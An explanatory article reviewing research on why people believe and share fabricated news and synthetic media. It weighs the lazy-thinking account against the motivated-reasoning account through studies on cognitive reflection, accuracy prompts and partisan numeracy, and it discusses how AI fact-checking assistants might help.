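# Why people believe synthetic media: motivated reasoning, inattention, and how AI fact-checkers should help

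## What a person judges when they meet fabricated content

Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is harmless, such as a beach scene that an advertiser generates instead of hiring a photographer, but some is presented as news. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. People doctored photographs and forged documents long before AI, but fakes now cost little to make. Language and image models let people produce realistic synthetic content quickly and in bulk, as Farooq and de Vreese write in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (2025).

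Psychologists disagree about why people believe fabricated news. Some hold that people think too little about whether what they see is accurate, while others hold that people accept what suits their political side. Most of the research behind both views concerns written headlines, and it is unclear how well it applies to pictures and voices. The disagreement also matters for how AI chatbots should respond, because people now ask them whether doubtful pictures and claims are real.

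### Three questions about one post

Eastmere, an invented town, is a week away from electing a mayor. The candidates are Dale, on the left, and Marsh, on the right. On Monday night a fire guts Marsh's campaign office, and nobody photographs it. By Tuesday lunchtime two posts are circulating.

One post has a dramatic picture of the office in flames, made with an image generator, and the words "Marsh's office burned down last night". The other has shaky phone footage of young men throwing bottles at police, with the caption "Dale supporters rioting in Eastmere last night". There was no riot in Eastmere, and the footage, though real, comes from another city three years ago, after a football match.

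Authenticity is whether a recording or document is what it appears to be, which is separate from whether the claim attached to it is true. The riot footage is authentic because it looks like a phone recording of men throwing bottles at police and is one, but the claim attached to it is false. In the fire post, the picture is fake but the claim is true.

Whether AI made something is a narrower question than whether it is authentic. In most of the cases that worry people, answering one also answers the other, but there are exceptions. A video game clip can pass for war footage with no AI involved, and a photographer can use AI to sharpen an authentic picture.

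Captions add to the confusion because they usually contain two claims. "Marsh's office burned down last night" is a claim about the town, but placing it under a picture also suggests that the picture shows the fire. If the fire happened but the picture is fabricated, a fact-checker who labels the post "fake" is right about the picture, but a reader may well think there was no fire.

In real cases, too, whether an image or video is authentic is a separate question from whether the claim made with it is true. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about circulating claims over several months. Its questions covered an AI-generated image of Jewish charity ambulances burning in Golders Green, London, where there had been a real arson attack in March, and genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates with a false caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model,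 answered that the market footage was AI-generated. (Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel.) That answer would lead a reader to reject the false caption for the wrong reason, and a reader who later learned that the footage was genuine might decide that the caption was true.

People sometimes share both kinds of misleading picture about the same event. After the recent attacks on Riyadh airport, people shared AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport as if they showed the attacks, according to Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page. A tool that only detects AI would miss the Dubai video.

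Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026) describes a clip that appears to show Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism. Its creator drew the script from her book *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and called the result "a dramatized synthesis in her voice — not a direct quotation". The recording is fake because she never gave the lecture. People who have read the book can judge whether the clip represents her views fairly, and whether those views are correct is a separate question.

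Deciding whether to share a post is different from deciding whether it is true. A Marsh supporter might share the riot video without caring much whether it is true, because it is funny or will annoy a relative. A Dale supporter might believe every word about the fire and not share it. Someone else might share either post to ask whether it's real. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, a review of the research, report a substantial gap between what people believe and what they share, so researchers can't simply treat a study of sharing as a study of belief.

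These distinctions matter when interpreting survey results. Suppose researchers show people the fire post and ask, "Is this real?" One participant says yes because she heard the sirens and correctly believes there was a fire in town. Another says yes because he mistakenly believes the photograph is authentic. Their answers look identical in the data.

### Two explanations

Inattention covers two different failures: lazy thinking when judging content and distraction when sharing it. A lazy thinker wonders whether a riot video is true but accepts the first answer that comes to mind, and ends up with a false belief. A distracted person could have told that the video was dubious, but shares it without considering whether it is true because they are thinking about the joke or who will see it. The evidence for lazy thinking comes largely from comparing more and less reflective people, while the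 evidence for distraction comes largely from experiments that bring accuracy to mind before people choose what to share, so one explanation could hold up even if the other fails. Pennycook and Rand attribute the gap between what people believe and what they share mostly to inattention, and less to people deliberately spreading falsehoods.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the person wants, here usually one that favours their political side. On this account, a Marsh supporter who sees the riot video looks for a reason to accept it and is quickly satisfied by the fact that the riot appears on video. A Dale supporter looks for a reason to reject it and notices that the police are in short sleeves in November. The Dale supporter reaches the right answer, but he would have looked for flaws just as eagerly in a genuine recording. Unlike lazy thinking, motivated reasoning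 can involve hard thought, all of it aimed at the preferred conclusion. Some versions of the account also predict that better reasoners will be more partisan, because they are better at finding excuses.

Researchers usually measure how readily people check their own first thoughts with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of puzzles that the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The arithmetic is easy once a person doubts the first answer, and the test is meant to measure that doubt, which psychologists call cognitive reflection. However, people who are comfortable with numbers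 have an advantage on the test whatever their habits of mind, so it doesn't measure reflection alone.

They also need to know which political side an item favours. Content is congruent when it favours the side of the person judging it and incongruent when it goes against that side. The riot post is congruent for a Marsh supporter and incongruent for a Dale supporter. Congruence therefore depends on both the item and the person, so a study has to record both.

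The explanations make different predictions on those two measures. If lazy thinking is the cause, people with high CRT scores should be better at separating true items from false ones, whichever side the items favour. Motivated reasoning predicts that people will judge congruent items more leniently than incongruent ones, and its stronger versions predict that this gap will widen as CRT scores rise. The test is less clean in practice, because a person can be good at telling true from false and still be lenient towards their own side. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of such judgements, separates the ability to tell true from false (d′) from the readiness to call things true (c).

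### What the surveys ask, and what they leave out

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Participants see a series of true and false headlines, sometimes with a photograph and laid out like social media posts, and rate how accurate each one is or how likely they would be to share it. The method is cheap, lets researchers choose exactly what people see, and allows thousands of people to take part from home.

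In *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023) reviewed 759 studies from 2016 to July 2022 that showed people misinformation. About 63% used text alone and another 32% used text with an image. The text was usually a sentence or two. Nine studies used deepfakes. Researchers measured belief in 78% of the studies and intention to share in 18%, but recorded actual sharing in only five studies. Half the studies drew their participants from the United States. Fewer than 7% left any delay between showing the item and measuring its effect, even though people tend to encounter a real rumour more than once and act on it later, if at all.

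More than half of the studies showed people only false items. A participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score on such a test, so researchers can't use the score to distinguish good judgement from blanket suspicion.

Two further gaps in the evidence bear directly on the dispute. First, studies of bare headlines test only whether people think a claim sounds right, because a headline has no shadows or lip movements to inspect. They may tell us little about how people decide whether a video is genuine. Second, accuracy ratings can reveal lazy thinking but not distraction, because asking "How accurate is this?" makes participants think about accuracy. To detect distraction, a study has to measure sharing, preferably by people who haven't just been asked whether the content is true.

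### How much of it there is

AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its comment piece *What's the harm?* (5 October 2026). Full Fact suspected AI in at least 27 of the fact checks it published in October 2025, up from four in November 2024, though it warned that this was not a rigorous count (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025).

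Elsewhere in Europe the share is lower but has also grown. *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), shows that 235 of the 1,525 fact checks published by 35 organisations in the EU and Norway in September 2026 involved AI, or 15%. EDMO (2025) reported 12% for October 2025, then a record.

These figures are shares of the cases fact-checkers take on, not of what people see. EDMO told the EESC (the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body) that it gets its numbers by sending fact-checkers a monthly questionnaire about the disinformation they detected. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, might do damage and can be settled, and they pass over nearly everything that is true. AI content could therefore make up a quarter of their cases and still be a very small part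 of anybody's feed. Its share of cases could also rise while feeds stayed the same, if fact-checkers got better at spotting AI or found AI pictures quicker to debunk than distorted statistics.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 91,452 misleading posts that X users had flagged through the Community Notes feature. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertaining content than the others. This sample, too, includes only posts that someone chose to flag, and a sample selected another way could contain a different mix.

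For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and drew tens of millions of views. They judged 94 substantively misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. But they found a substantive potential for harm in just 46, through routes that included street violence, scams and bad health advice, and little or no such potential in the other 66. To estimate this potential, they applied a risk model to each item; they did not trace what its viewers went on to do. They call the collection a snapshot, and it includes chatbots' false statements as well as fabricated pictures and recordings, so the proportions shouldn't be generalized to all AI content.

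Full Fact warned in its June 2026 report that the misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). In the Eastmere example, the real video with the false caption is probably the more typical problem.

### What an assistant could do about it

In the foreword to that June report, Full Fact (2026) describes people who increasingly receive automated summaries and ready-made answers instead of finding and weighing sources themselves. An AI assistant asked about the riot video can help in roughly three ways. It can prompt reflection, for instance by asking what in the footage ties it to Eastmere, and leave the judgment to the person. It can supply priors (the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the item), for instance by telling them how rarely election weeks in such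 towns bring riots and how often old football footage turns up under new captions. Or it can give a verdict, telling them that the footage is authentic and the caption false.

Which of these remedies would work seems to depend on what has gone wrong. A good question may be enough for a lazy thinker. A distracted sharer needs to see the question before they share, and an assistant that waits for people to consult it will mostly miss them, because anyone who asks "is this real?" is already thinking about accuracy. Sound background facts might bring Dale's and Marsh's supporters closer if they disagree because they started with different beliefs about how each other's side behaves. But if each side wants a particular answer, the same facts may only give them more to argue with, and the losing side may dismiss a verdict as biased.

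A careful person with no stake in the election could study a good synthetic image, like the picture of the fire, for ten minutes and find nothing wrong with it. Neither motivated reasoning nor inattention explains this case. More thought won't help if there is no flaw to notice, so that person needs information from outside the picture.

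## The case that people think too little

If lazy thinking explains belief in fabricated stories, reflective people should believe fewer of them, even when the stories fit their politics. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand compared this prediction with one from Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies political reasoning. Kahan expected reflective people to be more likely to believe fabricated stories that fit their politics.

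### Reflective people and far-fetched headlines

Pennycook and Rand ran their first study in January 2017, two months after Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election. They recruited 802 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed each of them 30 headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Fifteen were true and came from mainstream outlets. The other fifteen were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked, such as "Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta". A third of each set favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and a third were not about politics. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, solved seven CRT puzzles (four of them without numbers) and said whether they would pick Clinton or Trump if they had to.

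Pennycook and Rand measured discernment by subtracting each participant's ratings of false headlines from their ratings of true ones. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) had a modest correlation with discernment of .27, where 1 would be perfect. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people in the top half on the CRT would also be in the top half on discernment, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was still .22 after controlling for age, gender, education and conservatism. It was .24 after excluding headlines that participants remembered seeing, so the link wasn't just due to reflective people recognising stories they had already read.

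The second study was larger, with 2,644 people and 24 political headlines, 12 true and 12 false. Its data came from the control groups of experiments on fact-checkers' warnings, for which the researchers had recruited extra conservatives. Nearly half the headlines were new. The correlation was .22, or .19 after the same adjustments.

In both studies, people with higher CRT scores were no more likely than those with lower scores to believe fakes that favored their own side. Among Clinton supporters, CRT scores correlated with belief in pro-Democrat fakes at −.25 in the first study and −.20 in the second. Among Trump supporters, the correlation with belief in pro-Republican fakes was −.08 in the first study, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and −.14 in the second.

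Participants were also better at telling true from false among congruent headlines than among incongruent ones, by .32 of a standard deviation in the first study and .18 in the second. Pennycook and Rand took this as evidence against motivated reasoning in general, since partisan loyalty should make people worst at judging stories that favor their own side. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can discern well and still be lenient toward their own side. The same participants rated congruent fakes as more accurate than incongruent fakes, and the gap between true and false was wider for congruent headlines because they were even more lenient toward the true ones. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski has based an objection on this point. Pennycook and Rand suggested that the leniency came from different prior beliefs about what is plausible, but they didn't test that.

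In their third study, Pennycook and Rand tested what reflective people were responding to. They measured how strongly CRT scores were associated with belief in each of the 44 political headlines, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters, and compared the results with another group's ratings of how likely each headline was to be true. The more plausible the headline, the more positive the association between CRT scores and belief, with correlations of .80 for Clinton supporters and .82 for Trump supporters. The headline's political slant made no reliable difference. Reflective people believed far-fetched headlines less than others did and plausible ones more.

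Checking whether a story sounds likely helps as long as false stories sound unlikely. Most of the fakes in these studies did, because people who invent stories to go viral tend to choose outlandish ones. On this evidence, though, reflective people might be slightly more likely than others to believe a fabrication that sounded ordinary. But the set contained few highly plausible headlines, and among the plausible ones alone the correlation fell to .30 and was not statistically significant. Studies of video would need to test whether the link with the CRT holds for deepfakes, which can make an unlikely event look real.

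### Slanted stories about real events

Far-fetched fabrications may also be a poor test of motivated reasoning, because partisans can find few reasons to believe them. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which describe real events in a slanted or misleading way. One headline began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox". It referred to a real interview in which Trump acknowledged that his lawyer Michael Cohen had worked for him on the Stormy Daniels affair, but left out what Trump had said.

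Ross and colleagues showed 30 headlines (ten false, ten hyperpartisan and ten true) to 996 people on Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, a survey supplier that matched its sample to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Half of each sample judged whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", and the other half said whether they would share it.

If Kahan is right, people with higher CRT scores should believe misleading congruent content more. The correlations from both papers are below, with "n.s." marking those too small to distinguish from zero.

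| Congruent content | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines, Pennycook and Rand, first study | −.25 | −.08 (n.s.) |
| False headlines, Pennycook and Rand, second study | −.20 | −.14 |
| False headlines, Ross and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | −.36 | −.35 |
| False headlines, Ross and colleagues, Lucid | −.21 | −.11 (n.s.) |
| Hyperpartisan headlines, Ross and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | −.04 (n.s.) | −.21 |
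| Hyperpartisan headlines, Ross and colleagues, Lucid | −.10 (n.s.) | −.20 |

None of the twelve is positive. The hyperpartisan results are weaker for Clinton supporters, whose CRT scores barely predicted whether they would accept a slanted story about Trump. Reflective Clinton supporters were still better at telling true congruent headlines from hyperpartisan ones, but mainly because they believed the true ones more.

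On Mechanical Turk, Trump supporters with higher CRT scores rated true pro-Republican headlines as more accurate (a correlation of .22) and true pro-Democrat headlines as less accurate (−.21). Ross and colleagues acknowledged that this is close to what Kahan predicted. The Lucid sample leaned the same way, but the correlations were tiny. Ross and colleagues offered several possible reasons, including an unlucky choice of headlines, a greater tendency towards motivated reasoning among reflective conservatives, and the mixing of libertarians, who tend to do well on the CRT, with other Trump supporters. They hadn't designed the study to choose between these.

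Most of the links were also weaker in the Lucid sample. Its members had lower and less varied CRT scores, and less variation makes any correlation harder to find. But the Lucid sample also resembles the American public more closely, so the Mechanical Turk figures may be too high for the country as a whole.

### Taking away the time to think

Reflective people also differ from less reflective people in other ways, such as schooling and knowledge, so comparing the two groups can't show that the thinking itself helps. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) changed how much each participant could think. Participants memorized a pattern of five dots in a grid. While holding it in memory, they had seven seconds to read a headline and say whether it accurately described a real event. They then saw the headline again and gave a second answer, without the dots or the time limit.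 A comparison group answered only once, with no time limit. The main experiment had 1,012 participants, who each judged 16 political headlines.

Given time to reconsider, people called fewer false headlines accurate and about the same number of true ones. Reconsidering raised the odds of accepting a true headline, relative to the odds of accepting a false one, by an estimated 43% (0.36 in log odds). The improvement was somewhat larger (0.47) in a pre-test with 623 people and non-political headlines.

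Participants believed headlines that suited their politics more than headlines that didn't, and this gap was practically the same in their fast answers, given within seven seconds, as in their slow ones (a change of 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.17). This counts against the idea that people use extra thought to talk themselves into their side's stories. It also gives little support to the hope that more thought will cure partisanship.

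The seven-second limit was the average reading time in a pre-test, so slower readers may have been guessing at headlines they hadn't finished. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reading the whole headline rather than reflecting on it. People also seem to have stuck with their first answer to some extent. On incongruent headlines, those who had already given a fast answer ended up less accurate than those who answered only once. Even so, this is the best evidence for lazy thinking, because the experimenters controlled people's opportunity to think instead of inferring how much they thought from a puzzle score.

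### Believing a story and sharing it

Lazy thinking concerns what people believe, while the evidence for distraction begins with the gap between what they believe and what they share. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) measured this gap in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They showed 36 political headlines, half of them false, to about 1,000 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter and said they would consider sharing political content. A random half judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it.

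Participants asked to judge accuracy rated true headlines as accurate far more often than false ones, a difference of 55.9 percentage points. Whether a headline matched their politics made a difference of only 10.1 points. Among participants asked what they would consider sharing, a headline's truth made a difference of only 5.9 points, while matching their politics made a difference of 19.3. This group would have considered sharing 37.4% of the false headlines that matched their politics, but the group judging accuracy rated only 18.2% of such headlines as accurate. For example, 15.7% of Republicans thought a fabricated story about the arrest of over 500 "Migrant Caravaners" with suicide vests was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

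When the researchers asked people how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important". That answer is evidence against the obvious reading that people don't much care about truth when a story helps their side, though people might say it to look good. The researchers favored the explanation that people do care about accuracy, but a social media feed turns their attention to other things, such as how friends will react.

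Being reflective doesn't seem to protect against this very well. In the sharing half of their study, Ross and colleagues found that people on Mechanical Turk with higher CRT scores were less willing to share headlines of nearly every kind, true ones included. Among Trump supporters in both samples, CRT scores had little or no link to sharing true headlines over false ones.

### Reminding people about accuracy

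The two explanations of the gap predict different responses to a reminder about accuracy. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) describes the rival account as one in which people knowingly share falsehoods. If so, a reminder shouldn't change much, because they already realise the content is false. If people are distracted instead, a reminder should make them choosier about what they share.

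Pennycook and colleagues therefore asked some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help with another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share each of 24 political headlines. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, the accuracy prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by 5.5 and 5.8 points on a 100-point scale but did not affect willingness to share true ones. The result held in a third experiment with 1,268 people matched to the US population. In that experiment, another group rated how funny the first headline was and responded like people who had seen no prompt. The reduction was largest for the headlines people found least believable, as expected if the prompt works by getting them to use judgement they already have.

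The researchers then tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the sharing of false headlines. They had 710 people either share as usual or rate each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it. Of the false headlines that people would ordinarily share, they stopped sharing 51.2% when they had to rate accuracy first, which the researchers attributed to inattention. People shared another 33.1% and rated them accurate, which the researchers called confusion. People shared the remaining 15.8% despite rating them inaccurate.

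These percentages need careful interpretation. Participants who had just called a headline false would look foolish saying they'd share it, so the 15.8% probably understates how often people knowingly share falsehoods. The difference between distraction and confusion was not statistically significant. The researchers also define confusion to include false beliefs that come from politically motivated reasoning as well as from ignorance, so the percentages don't show which of the two main explanations accounts for people's false beliefs.

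*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), a study of Chinese readers, fits the general picture. Participants who had just judged each claim were more willing to share the ones they had misjudged. This suggests that sharing follows belief more closely once people have considered accuracy, though the order of the questions may have produced some of the effect.

Surveys measure hypothetical sharing, so Pennycook and colleagues also ran an experiment on Twitter. They chose 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy, and sent each a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. They randomized the date of each message so they could compare users who had just received it with users who had not yet been sent one. In the 24 hours after the message, the average quality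 of the news sources users shared rose by 0.007 from 0.34, on a scale where the *New York Times* scores 0.93. The increase was about 2%, or 4.8% counting only days on which the user would have tweeted. It appeared in retweets without comment, where one would expect users to be more distracted, but not in posts where they had added their own words.

This is a small effect from a single message that many recipients may never have opened. But the sample included only people who had followed the researchers' accounts back, no comparison group received a message on another topic, and the researchers scored whole websites instead of individual stories. A later experiment with a more realistic feed, *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* (2023), also found that prompts improved the quality of the news people shared, without affecting their likes or sharing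 of social posts.

### How large the effect is, and for whom

Pennycook and Rand's group pooled 20 of its own survey experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and had no clear effect on true ones. Without a prompt, sharing discernment (the gap between willingness to share true headlines and willingness to share false ones) was only 5.3 points. The prompt added 3.8 points, so the same result can also be reported as a 72% increase in discernment. Reports that a prompt "doubles" or "triples" discernment usually describe a few points added to a very small gap.

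*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) reports an independent attempt to replicate one such finding, from a 2020 experiment with COVID-19 headlines. The researchers followed the original procedure, with some newer headlines supplied by the original team. Their first 701 participants showed no effect (p = .67), although the sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. They then added 882 people, as their plan required, and found a small effect (p = .017, not corrected for having looked at the data twice). The difference between willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.8 times as large with the prompt as without it in the original experiment, and 1.4 times as large in the replication.

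They also noticed that the original team had predicted that prompts would reduce the sharing of false headlines, but had found that they increased the sharing of true ones, and had not mentioned the prediction in the paper. The replication and the political experiments described above both found what the team had first predicted. That makes the effect more believable, even if it is smaller than early reports suggested.

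Roozenbeek called the prompt's effect "small and fleeting" in *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science. The evidence for "fleeting" is thin. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that the effect might fade over the 30 headlines (p = .052), and an exploratory analysis suggested that it was concentrated in the first few. In eight experiments by Pennycook and Rand's group, with 10,236 people, the effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines and then held steady. These results cover only a few minutes. None of the experiments tested whether a prompt still worked the following week, and people may start to scroll past a reminder they see every day.

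The longest argument was about whether prompts work on Republicans. In the replication, the prompt had a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans. The difference between the two groups was not significant, however, so it could easily have been chance. In 2022 a group led by van der Linden wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. The two sides then analysed the same data together. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel and colleagues (2024) pooled 21 studies with 27,828 people and ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying, for example, who counted as a Republican. Prompts improved sharing among Republicans in all 70 versions, but in half of them the effect was significantly weaker for Republicans than for Democrats.

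Accuracy nudges reduced the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis, according to *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024), a Cornell University report. Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams now agreed that the effect on Republicans was real, but not on whether it was smaller than the effect on Democrats. It does seem to be smaller for the simplest prompt, which asks people to rate a single headline, but the claim of "little to no effect" on Republicans was too strong.

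A prompt can only help people who would recognise the falsehood if they thought about it, which may explain much of this variation. In the pooled experiments, prompts worked better on people with higher CRT scores and had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the survey's attention checks. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), describes a 16-country study in which prompts improved sharing intentions in some countries but not in those where more people already believed the misinformation. If most of Marsh's supporters sincerely believe that there was a riot in Eastmere, reminding them to share only what is true will not stop them from sharing the video.

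### A helpful trait need not be the missing cause

Pennycook and Rand concluded in 2019 that "people fall for fake news because they fail to think". Their data show that people who do well on a set of puzzles judge headlines somewhat better, but this doesn't establish that failing to think is the main reason people believe fake news. Reflection could help everyone a little even if most false beliefs came from something else, such as partisan wishes, bad information or a fake with no visible flaws.

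The helpful trait may not be reflection, either, since numeracy and general intelligence also raise CRT scores. Pennycook and Rand accept this, but cite research in which the test still predicted people's beliefs after controlling for both. Bago and colleagues, however, found that people with high CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones even when they had to answer within seven seconds while remembering the dots, which left hardly any time to reflect. The advantage grew when they had more time, but some of it must come from what these people know or from better first guesses.

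The timed experiment shows that thinking improves judgement, but not how much false belief outside the laboratory comes from not thinking. The accuracy-prompt experiments can't show this either, because they measure sharing rather than belief. *Trust issues* (2025), a study of adolescents, found that an accuracy prompt made the older participants more careful about which websites they would share but did not change which sources they trusted.

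Asking people about accuracy doesn't get rid of false belief. The participants who called 18.2% of false congruent headlines accurate were asked directly about accuracy and had no seven-second deadline. Some may still have answered without thinking. Others may have thought and found the story convincing because it fitted what they already believed about the other side, or because they wanted it to be true.

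## The case that people believe what suits their side

Wanting a story to be true is rarely enough to make a person believe it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the standard account of the subject, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories for support and don't notice that the search is one-sided. A student who hopes to do well remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, predicts that she will do well, and feels that she has weighed the evidence. If she had hoped for a different result, she might have used the same memories to justify the opposite prediction.

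A Marsh supporter watching the riot video may remember a rude Dale canvasser and a scuffle at a rally, and decide that a riot is plausible. She would find it much harder to believe that Dale had personally robbed a bank, even if she wanted to. Kunda noted that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Motivated reasoning therefore has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as shaky footage with a caption is.

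Kunda distinguished two motives that can drive reasoning, the wish to reach a particular conclusion and the wish to be accurate. In the experiments she reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but only if they expected this before they saw the evidence. If the same holds for news, an appeal to accuracy may come too late for someone who has already watched the riot video as a partisan. Trying to be accurate also fails when people don't know a better way to think about the problem. In one study, it made their judgements worse because they gave more weight to irrelevant details.

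Critics in the 1970s pointed out that differing expectations could explain nearly every finding of this kind, even if people's wishes had no effect on what they believed. The same objection applies to the research on news.

### Loyalty against accuracy

Kunda's account covers any wish, including the wish to be healthy or clever. Van Bavel and Pereira (2018), in *The partisan brain*, apply it to party loyalty. Belonging to a party gives people company, status and a sense of what is right, and a belief that clashes with the party's puts those benefits at risk. They express the trade-off in a formula:

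V = w₁ × Accuracy − (w₂ × Belonging + w₃ × Status + w₄ × Moral + …)

V is the value a person places on having an accurate belief, and each w is the weight that person gives to a goal at that moment. The full version includes more goals. If the accuracy term is larger than the sum in brackets, the person follows the evidence. Otherwise, the person adopts the party's belief, which may or may not be correct. For scientists, jurors and investigative journalists, the minus sign can become a plus because their group respects them for getting things right.

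Nobody has measured the weights, so the formula is mainly illustrative. It does predict that anything that raises the weight on accuracy, such as paying people for correct answers or asking them to justify their judgements, will shrink the gap between the two sides.

In one study that Van Bavel and Pereira cite, participants watched video of a protest. Some believed that the protesters opposed abortion, while others believed that they opposed military recruitment on a campus. Republicans favoured police intervention more than Democrats did when they thought the protesters were liberals, and the pattern reversed when they thought the protesters were conservatives. Since everyone saw the same footage, the difference came from what people had heard about it. Captions on online videos have the same effect. Van Bavel and Pereira take the study as a sign that politics may affect perception itself,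 though they call that idea controversial. Participants could also have seen the same thing and judged it differently.

### Why reflection might make it worse

Kahan goes further and argues that it makes sense for each person to read evidence the way their group does, although the result is bad for everyone if all do it. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion is the wrong one for their circle can lose friends, standing and even work. Kahan thinks this happens only with the few facts that have become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans don't split by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

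Kahan expects the partisan gap to be widest among the people who reason best. In his account, anyone can find out what their side thinks, but good reasoners can also find evidence for it and spot flaws in the evidence against it.

Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as letting one's politics determine how much weight to give evidence. The proper weight is the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose footage like the Eastmere video is three times as likely to appear if there was a riot as if there wasn't. Someone who put the odds of a riot at one to ten should now put them at three to ten. A motivated Marsh supporter treats the footage as if the ratio were twenty, while a motivated Dale supporter treats it as if the ratio were one, so that seeing it doesn't change their odds at all.

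Kahan distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people's existing beliefs determine how much weight they give new evidence. The two usually look alike, because partisans already hold their side's beliefs. Researchers can tell them apart on new questions, where people have no firm beliefs yet but may still have a side. Kahan also rejects studies that treat merely failing to change one's mind as bias, since a person can give new evidence its full weight and still not move far from a strong starting belief.

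### Skin cream and handguns

Kahan's best-known evidence comes from a problem about a table of numbers. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave it to 1,111 American adults in 2013. Some of them read about an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the figures:

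| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. Because the groups differ in size, the correct answer depends on proportions. About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so on these figures the cream did harm. A participant who looked only at the raw counts could easily conclude that the cream works, because 223 users got better, while only 75 users got worse and only 107 non-users got better.

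Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, which made the cream look harmful at first glance and helpful after the division. The remaining participants saw the numbers as a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. The headings now referred to crime going down or up, and each person saw one of two versions with opposite correct answers. Everyone also took a nine-item test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, which included the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test.

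Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. When it was about the skin cream, people who scored higher on the numeracy test did better whatever their politics. When it was about the handgun ban, a high score helped mainly if the correct answer suited the participant's side.

Kahan's explanation is that people stop working on the problem once they have an answer they like. In the version where the ban seems at first glance to increase crime, a liberal dislikes that answer. If she is good with numbers, she keeps going, does the division and finds that the ban reduced crime. A liberal who is bad with numbers dislikes the first answer just as much but can't work out the right one. In the other version, the ban seems at first glance to reduce crime. Both liberals like that answer and stop there, so both get it wrong. Conservatives do the same with the versions reversed.

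Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it went against it. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points. Partisans showed no such gap on the skin cream question.

The numerate partisans were "more biased" only in that they were much better than other people at reading welcome data, which widened the gap. They were no worse at reading unwelcome data. The finding was also fragile from the start, because it came from a single political topic and was imprecise. The gap grew by 20 points with numeracy, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

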